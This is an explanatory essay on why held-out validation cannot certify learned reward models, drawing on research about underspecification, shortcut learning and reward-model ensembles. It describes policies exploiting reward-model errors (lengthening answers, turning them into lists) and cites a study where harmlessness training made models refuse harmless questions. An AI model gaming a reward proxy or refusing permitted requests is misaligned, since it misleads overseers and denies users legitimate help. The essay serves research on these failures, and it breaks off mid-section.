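# Why validation on training-like data cannot certify a learned reward model or value proxy

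## What a held-out test measures and what certifying would require

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers of language models train reward models on human or automated judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They then use the scores to choose among answers or to train the language model further. Reward models are one kind of value proxy, a learned stand-in for what people want. Other kinds include classifiers of harmful content and the goals that agents acquire in training.

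Before relying on a value proxy, developers usually test it by in-distribution validation. They set aside some of the labelled examples, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on those they set aside. A good result is a fair estimate of accuracy on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show which rule the model has learned. If the better answers in the data are nearly always longer, a model that counts words will pass the test, as will one that recognises quality. The difference will show only on other data, often after someone has used the scores for selection or training. Certifying a proxy means establishing, with a stated error and confidence, that it will serve its purpose under the conditions in which people will use it. In-distribution validation can't establish this because of how reward models are made and used.

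### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeler reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

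Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from this probability. For each labelled pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs ranked in the wrong order. The scorer is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

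The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so any feature of the text that widens that difference in the right direction lowers the loss, whether or not the feature reflects quality.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

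Held-out accuracy is the share of set-aside pairs in which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes it out for a test set $S$, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)]\Big)$$

Some tests are stricter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define accuracy over one preferred answer and several rejected ones, and the preferred answer must score higher than every rejected one.

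The InstructGPT team divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on the labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6 percent on those who had not. The labelers themselves agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A reward model with accuracy in the low seventies therefore predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. Its errors, on a quarter or more of the pairs, look like ordinary human disagreement, so a systematic fault among them can go unnoticed.

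### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. A language model, here called the policy, produces n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method requires no further training, but the policy has to generate n answers for every prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps climbing while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage:

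$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one gives the score more pull. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

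$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential in its score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so it changes the policy, but it does not change held-out accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way, in the test set and outside it, and still train different policies.

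### What the held-out score establishes

Within its limits, the held-out score is strong evidence. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives Hoeffding's inequality for error in one direction. Doubling that bound covers both directions, so with n independent test pairs, the chance that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by t or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 2,000 gives t = 0.0304. A reward model that scores 72 percent on 2,000 pairs therefore has a true accuracy between about 69 and 75 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The bound holds for a neural network of any size, trained in any way, and for any data distribution.

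The bound assumes that the test pairs are drawn independently from the same source as the pairs the claim covers. Correlated pairs weaken it. When each prompt supplies 36 comparisons, 2,000 pairs can come from only 56 prompts, so the sample is much smaller than it seems. The InstructGPT team at least split its data by user, so no test prompt came from a user whose other prompts were in training. The bound also assumes that the developers fixed the model before anyone saw its test results. Reusing the test set undermines this assumption. If developers test twenty models on the same set, 95 percent confidence in each score does not mean 95 percent confidence that none of the twenty is misleading, and a developer who uses the last result to adjust the next model is in effect fitting to the test set.

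Careful practice can meet all of these conditions, but the one that matters most here is "the same source". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because that performance is an average, it doesn't limit how badly the model can do on a small class of inputs. More test data only make the estimate of the average more precise. Raising the number of pairs from 2,000 to about 18,400 reduces the margin from three points to one, but the added pairs still come from the same source as the first 2,000.

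### Why the promise stops there

A test can compare candidate rules only on the inputs it contains, and usually more than one rule does well on those. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports experiments that trained language models against a reward model for harmlessness, then rescored the answers with a second reward model not used in training. Where training put most of the weight on harmlessness, the language models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the second penalized them. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, the two reward models did not conflict in this way, because refusing is the right response there. A test built only from such prompts could not have distinguished the rule "refuse" from the rule "avoid harm".

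Different rules can earn the same held-out score, but training produces only one of them. Which one it produces depends on factors that don't affect that score, such as the random starting weights or the schedule of step sizes. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A developer who selects on held-out score alone has no way to choose the intended rule over the others, even when it is among the candidates and scores as well as any of them.

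The last step is to extend the result to other inputs. Users may ask questions unlike those in the data, or the developer may optimize against the score and so change the answers the reward model has to rate.

Suppose labelers mark the truly better answer 75 percent of the time and err at random otherwise. We test two judges against their labels, one that scores quality perfectly and one that picks the answer with more words. The quality judge agrees with the labels on 75 percent of pairs regardless of the data. If the better answer is also the longer one in a share s of pairs, the length judge's accuracy against the labels is 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s).

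| Pairs in which the better answer is longer | Quality judge | Length judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 98% | 75% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% |

Suppose the validation data are those in the row with 98 percent. On 2,000 pairs the two judges disagree about 40 times, and a person who had both judges could inspect those 40 pairs and find that the labels match the quality judge's choice in about 30. The developer has only one model and its score of 74 percent, which is well within three points of what a perfect judge would get. Length here is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right label in the data but is not what the label is meant to track, and the word-counting rule is a shortcut. A stress test that pairs short, good answers with long, padded ones would expose this shortcut at once. But somebody has to suspect length first, and a stress test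 for length would not detect a shortcut based on tone.

### How selection moves the distribution

The inputs on which two judges disagree are rare at first, but optimization makes them common because it searches for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes.

Suppose a policy's answers are bad in some particular way 0.5 percent of the time, and a reward model scores exactly those answers above all others. In a held-out test on pairs of answers from this policy, exactly one answer has the flaw in 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1 percent, of pairs. Misranking these pairs can therefore lower accuracy by at most about one point, or some 20 pairs in 2,000, which is well within the three-point margin.

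If the same reward model is used for best-of-64, a flawed answer wins whenever at least one of the 64 has the flaw. The chance of that is 1 − 0.995^64, or 27.4 percent, so a flaw present in one answer in 200 now reaches the user on more than one prompt in four. The chance is 7.7 percent with n = 16 and 72 percent with n = 256. Neither the reward model nor the underlying policy has changed. The outputs also stay fairly close to the original policy by the usual measure, KL divergence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence between best-of-n and the original policy, which is about 3.2 for n = 64.

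The closed form for reinforcement learning leads to the same conclusion. Suppose all the sound answers have equal scores and the flawed ones score higher by a gap g. The flawed answers' share of the optimal policy's output is then 0.005e^(g/β) divided by 0.005e^(g/β) + 0.995, which reaches one half when g is about 5.3β. With β at 0.1, the gap need only be 0.53, which corresponds to a preference of only 63 percent under the Bradley-Terry formula.

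Real training need not reach that optimum. Shang and colleagues prove that in policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement-learning methods, an answer's direct effect on training is proportional to its current probability, so wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers make almost no difference to the result. The proof covers simplified policies with a single prompt, and its probability limit is strict because it shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The limit is about five in a million under modest assumptions (feature vectors of length one, one unit of training time, scores wrong by the full width of the scale, and a tolerated shift of 10 percentage points in the policy). A flaw at 0.5 percent is a thousand times too common for the theorem to cover. Some errors are therefore harmless in training, but held-out accuracy does not show whether a given model's errors are among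 them.

Certifying a reward model for use in training means making a claim about the outputs that the optimized policy produces, which Lamparth and colleagues call the policy-induced distribution. Hoeffding's inequality applies there too, so a developer could collect 2,000 fresh pairs from the optimized policy, pay labelers to judge them, and obtain the same three-point margin for that policy. But the next round of training would produce another policy, and the measurement would not apply to it. The other option is to restrict how far the policy may move from data already tested, and to prove what the restriction guarantees.

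### Three ways to learn the wrong rule

The length judge can win acceptance for different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, two rules fit the data equally well. The top row of the table shows this case, where every better answer is longer and both judges score 75 percent. A model could learn the intended rule with no loss of accuracy, but nothing in the data favors that rule over the other. D'Amour and colleagues point out that models that differ only in their random seed will then tend to behave differently on new inputs, so training several and comparing them can reveal the problem. Adding examples on which the rules disagree can fix it.

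Sometimes the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they took to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carries real information and the most accurate classifier on such data has to use it. In deployment, the classifier would help make the diagnosis before anyone had drawn the marks. Training a second copy would not reveal the problem, since it would learn to rely on the ink too, and a higher held-out score is if anything a bad sign. The developer needs data from a setting where the ink is missing.

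The labels themselves can also measure the wrong thing. If hurried labelers always mark the longer answer as better, a reward model that judges length scores 100 percent and one that judges quality scores lower, no matter how much data they label or where it comes from. The InstructGPT paper openly reports a mild version of this problem. Its labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but for the final evaluations the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The labelers also had to guess what each user wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves. A reward model could reproduce the training labels perfectly and still fail to reward what the final evaluations prioritized. Testing it on fresh pairs from the optimized policy would not reveal the mismatch if the labelers still followed the old instructions.

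## Identically trained predictors that part ways outside the test set

If different rules can get the same held-out score, training the same model twice should sometimes produce two different rules. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in 2020 on image classifiers, medical models and language models.

They define underspecification in terms of risk, a model's average loss on data from the training distribution. $\mathcal{F}^*$ is their name for the set of models that a training procedure could return and whose risk is close to the minimum. If this set contains many different models, the procedure is underspecified. This is harmless as long as the models behave alike wherever people use them.

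Nobody can list every member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ for a neural network, so the team sampled it by retraining the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran stress tests and compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of held-out scores. They also checked whether a copy's held-out score predicted its stress-test score, and whether the copies differed by more than chance. This method understates the problem because changing the seed reaches only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

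They used three types of stress test. A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some attribute, such as a patient's skin type, and compares accuracy across the groups. A shifted test uses new data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs with simulated snow. A contrastive test edits a single input and compares the outputs. For example, they tested whether language models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking".

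### A forecast that the data leave open

The simplest of the team's examples is an epidemic. In the standard model, an infected person passes the disease on at a rate of b per day and stays infectious for D days on average. With S susceptible and I infected people in a population of N, infections change at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = b\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. We can therefore estimate only this difference from early case counts, not b and D separately.

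Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day, which means that cases double about every three and a half days. A disease with b = 1.2 and D = 1 and a disease with b = 0.25 and D = 20 both fit this rate. In this model the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = bD. R is 1.2 for the short illness and 5 for the long one, so the peaks are 1.5 percent and 48 percent of the population. In a city of a million, about 15,000 people would be infected at the peak of the short illness and about 480,000 at the peak of the long one. Held-out case counts from the same early weeks would fit both forecasts equally well, no matter how many counts there were.

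D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from exactly this model, so the equations were correct and only the two numbers were unknown. The fitted forecasts still differed by orders of magnitude at the peak, depending on the value of D where the fitting started. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside information. They estimate D from clinical data on patients and b from data on people's contacts.

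### The spread between seeds

For image classification, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network already trained on a bigger dataset. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which corrupts the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies.

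| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the 50 identically trained ResNet-50 models varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst models would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. Picking the model with the best held-out score would not have helped, because the 95 percent intervals for the correlation between held-out score and accuracy on each corruption test all included zero.

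The spread was much smaller under some of the other shifts, but small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in behavior. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. Most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies, and comparing seeds does not reveal that shared loss. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points across copies.

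Medical imaging experiments show the same pattern, but on much smaller samples. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Their performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of the extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained after the team allowed for sample size (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A similar experiment with skin photographs was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked systematic for only one type (p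 = 0.03), and the team calls these results exploratory.

The language experiments used 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, made by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models 20 separate times. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On ordinary test pairs from the same genres as the training data, every copy scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.07 with scores on HANS, a stress test for models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so a copy that passed one could easily fail another. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. Reward models, which also start from pretrained language models, diverge in the same way.

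### When every copy makes the same mistake

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where every copy should learn the spurious feature because the most accurate rule depends on it, as with the surgical ink. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates structural failure with a classifier that can use an object's shape or its colour. Shape gives about 85 percent accuracy everywhere. Colour matches the label in up to 98 percent of training examples and is reversed in the shifted test. At 98 percent, ordinary training reached almost 99 percent accuracy on the training data and 14 percent on the shifted data. A rule based on shape alone stayed near 85 percent on both. On data like the training data, the shape rule would score about 14 points lower, so a developer who compared the two there would reject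 it.

Removing the spurious feature behind a structural failure lowers the held-out score, whereas ruling out the bad models in an underspecified procedure should not. The team found an example of the second case in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they altered the recorded time of day and the selection of blood tests, performance fell and varied more between copies of the model. Yet a version trained without timestamps did just as well on held-out data, so the original model had relied on them unnecessarily.

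Identically trained networks can also agree on a shortcut when the sound rule is just as accurate. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on held-out images with the same layout. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

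Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data, some work there but fail on held-out data, and some work on both but fail on data that differ systematically. The last kind are shortcuts, while the intended rule works on all three kinds of data. Geirhos and colleagues attribute which rule a model learns to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method, which together make some rules easier to learn than others. Their star-and-moon network was fully connected, so it had no built-in tendency to treat a shape alike wherever it appears. A convolutional network has that tendency and could not have taken the same shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove a compatible result, that gradient descent can make even a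 linear classifier rely on a spurious feature in tasks that are easy to solve without it.

Although disagreement between seeds therefore reveals underspecification, seeds can also agree on an unsound rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals and poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Retraining on the same scans with another seed could easily have produced the same rule. Detectors of harmful prompts have a similar weakness on unfamiliar datasets.

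### Accuracy on the line

A good objection to all this is that better held-out scores usually go with better scores elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5 percent of the variance among 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of a standard image dataset, and 98.4 percent among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but seldom off it. Accuracy on the shifted data was usually lower, but a developer who knew the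 line could predict by how much.

These results are compatible with the seed experiments. The 3,000 models differed widely in held-out accuracy, and the line describes the trend across that range. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only about a tenth of a point, which is too little to distinguish them using the line. Fitting the line also requires labelled data from the new distribution, which a developer could use to test the model directly.

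Miller and colleagues report exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where the shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95 percent held-out accuracy scored from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The relation was also weaker for photographs with simple random noise added, where held-out accuracy explained 44 percent of the variance in accuracy on the noisy images.

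Their theoretical model helps to explain when a line should appear. It has two classes of input, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift changes the distance between the clouds and moves their centres in a new direction. In this model,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})+k\cos\omega$$

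where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers a and k depend only on the shift and the spread of the data, while ω is the angle between the direction of the shift and the classifier's weight vector. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so cos ω is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line.

The paper's simulation uses a = 0.7 and d = 100,000. With those values and k = 2, a classifier with 95 percent held-out accuracy gets about 87.5 percent on the new data. For at least 95 percent of random directions, the last term changes this by less than half a percentage point. But if somebody who knows the classifier picks the worst direction, where cos ω = −1, accuracy falls to 20 percent even though the shift is no larger.

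Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models can break the linear relation. D'Amour and colleagues proved that, among simple neural networks with random first-layer weights, a small shift aimed at one network could triple its error while barely affecting another with the same held-out error. Optimizing a policy against a reward model resembles a targeted shift more than a random one, because the reward model's scores determine which outputs become common.

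### Lines that slope the other way

Miller and colleagues found noisy relations but no reversed ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went back to Camelyon17 and found reversals. They took ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The trend disappeared when the team plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks together. Those points formed a vertical line, with equal held-out accuracy but a wide range of accuracy at the new hospital.

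On such a plot, a vertical line indicates underspecification, while a falling line indicates the structural conflict, in which raising held-out accuracy lowers accuracy elsewhere. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling lines because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They found reversals, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. In these cases, developers who choose models by held-out accuracy discard the ones that perform best elsewhere.

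*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that benchmarks make the rising line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy look more common than it is. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. The line disappears under those conditions, so a benchmark with a clear line is not testing for that reliance. Most of the leading datasets the paper examines show a clear line.

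Averaging over a dataset can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for such groups, and some made up more than half of the test set. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that the search used thousands of trained models and set aside examples that are simply hard to classify. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the result is persuasive because the groups are large and their members have something recognisable in common.

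There is also still no reliable way to predict a particular model's accuracy under a new shift. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared algorithms designed for this purpose and found that most do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

### Searching for the alternative rule

Someone still has to suspect a shortcut before a stress test can expose it. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should have a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Tests need constant updating to meet the last condition. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was designed to be free of shortcuts, but researchers later found more of them than its designers had foreseen.

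One easy way to look for unsuspected shortcuts is to withhold information that the task requires. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) did this with sentence pairs from SNLI, another dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A small language model scored 89.4 percent with both sentences. A copy trained on the second sentence alone still scored 61.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Many of the answers can evidently be predicted from the wording of the second sentence. This shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether the model given both sentences uses it.

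*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for shortcuts and the check on whether a model uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then looks for signs that the classifier favours that label when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by enough, the program classifies the pattern as a shortcut the classifier was using.

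The search kept ten patterns in a standard set of sentence pairs, including shared words and negation, both already known to researchers. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither model relied on it. Retraining BERT to discount the patterns it used raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0 percent, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary data by at most 1.2 points.

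The program also worked on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 groups by toxicity label and by the identity mentioned, such as a religion. BERT averaged 92.6 percent accuracy overall but only 59.0 percent on the worst group. Six of the ten patterns the program found contained words for these identities, although it had no access to the identity labels. The patterns covered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". Using them to rebalance training raised accuracy on the worst group to 71.8 percent, about the same as earlier work had achieved with groups labelled by hand.

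These results are encouraging, but they come from old models, which Ravuru and Srivastava chose because earlier research had established which shortcuts the models use. They also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, and found patterns in length, formatting and headings. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label without error. But they did not check whether any reward model relies on these patterns.

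The program also can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, because every pattern has to be a line of code, so it might completely miss a reward model's preference for a confident tone. None of 95 candidate patterns survived in the part of RewardBench2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether that part has no shortcuts or has some that their code can't express.

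## Reward models with equal validation accuracy that produce different policies

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether reward models diverge outside their test data as the copies of BERT did. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source.

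The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data. For Reddit summaries at the middle size, T5-large, mean accuracy was 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 points for any task or size. Two models that each rank 69.3 percent of pairs correctly can still disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same errors, to 61 percent, if their errors never overlap.

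### Disagreement that grows with selection

The team first used the reward models for best-of-n selection. The table shows how often two T5-large reward models picked the same summary from n candidates.

| Candidates | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 65% | 39% | 6% |
| 64 | 55% | 26% | 2% |

With 64 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries about three times in four. Some of these disagreements could be harmless, since several of the 64 may be good, so the team also checked how each model scored the summaries that another had picked. On average, the model that picked a summary scored it 2.12 points higher than a single random summary. This gain was 92 percent as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 74 percent as large when scored by models with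 a different one.

A model's scores for the answers it selects will be too high, because selection favors answers it happens to overrate. This bias can't explain the difference between 92 and 74 percent, since neither group of models selected the answers. Models that share a pretraining run must therefore share some of their errors. Using larger models did not help, since even at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, scores from models with other pretraining runs showed only 76 percent of the gain.

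The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the team drew five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the larger effect of the pretraining seed to the representations learned in pretraining. Five copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same representations, so they tend to extrapolate alike. This weakens a common check, in which developers train a policy against one reward model and evaluate it with another. Bai and colleagues used this check in 2022 with two reward models trained on separate halves of their preference data. Both came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the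 check may have understated how much the policy exploited errors in the reward model it was trained against.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores in an ensemble should cancel some of those mistakes. But adding any constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the models can end up with different constants, which would make the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. To address this, the team added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models toward the same zero point.

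They then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. They combined the models' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes answers the models disagree about. The choice made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any of the others.

The evaluation used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, to count how often the selected answer scored above one from the original policy. For best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, it scored higher 85.3 percent of the time with a single model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble over fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0 percent with an ensemble over pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, with 32 candidates, the corresponding figures were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 percent.

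The benefit was clearer under reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. A lower β means a weaker KL penalty.

| β | Single model | Ensemble over fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble over pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
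| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns eventually show overoptimization. The ensemble over pretraining seeds let the policy be optimized further before quality dropped and made the drop much smaller, but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the score under this ensemble was still rising at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested.

T5-XXL's ratings are open to doubt because it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models and may make the same errors. The team therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's had.

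Some errors remained because every reward model in the ensemble made them. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In the task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

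The lists are the most troubling case for validation because nothing in the assistant data pointed to them. Preferred and rejected Reddit summaries differed slightly in length, so someone studying that data could have suspected a problem with length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from the data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that a heavily optimized policy's outputs are good.

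### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

These experiments hold accuracy nearly constant, but in practice developers choose among reward models whose accuracies differ and need to know whether the more accurate one will produce the better policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained each model on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed at random.

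Nobody has access to the true human reward function, so the team let each of the ten models stand in for it in turn, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 combinations. For each one they measured how often the proxy ranked pairs of answers as the "true" model did, then optimized a policy against the proxy and another against the true model. They compared the results with the ratio

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

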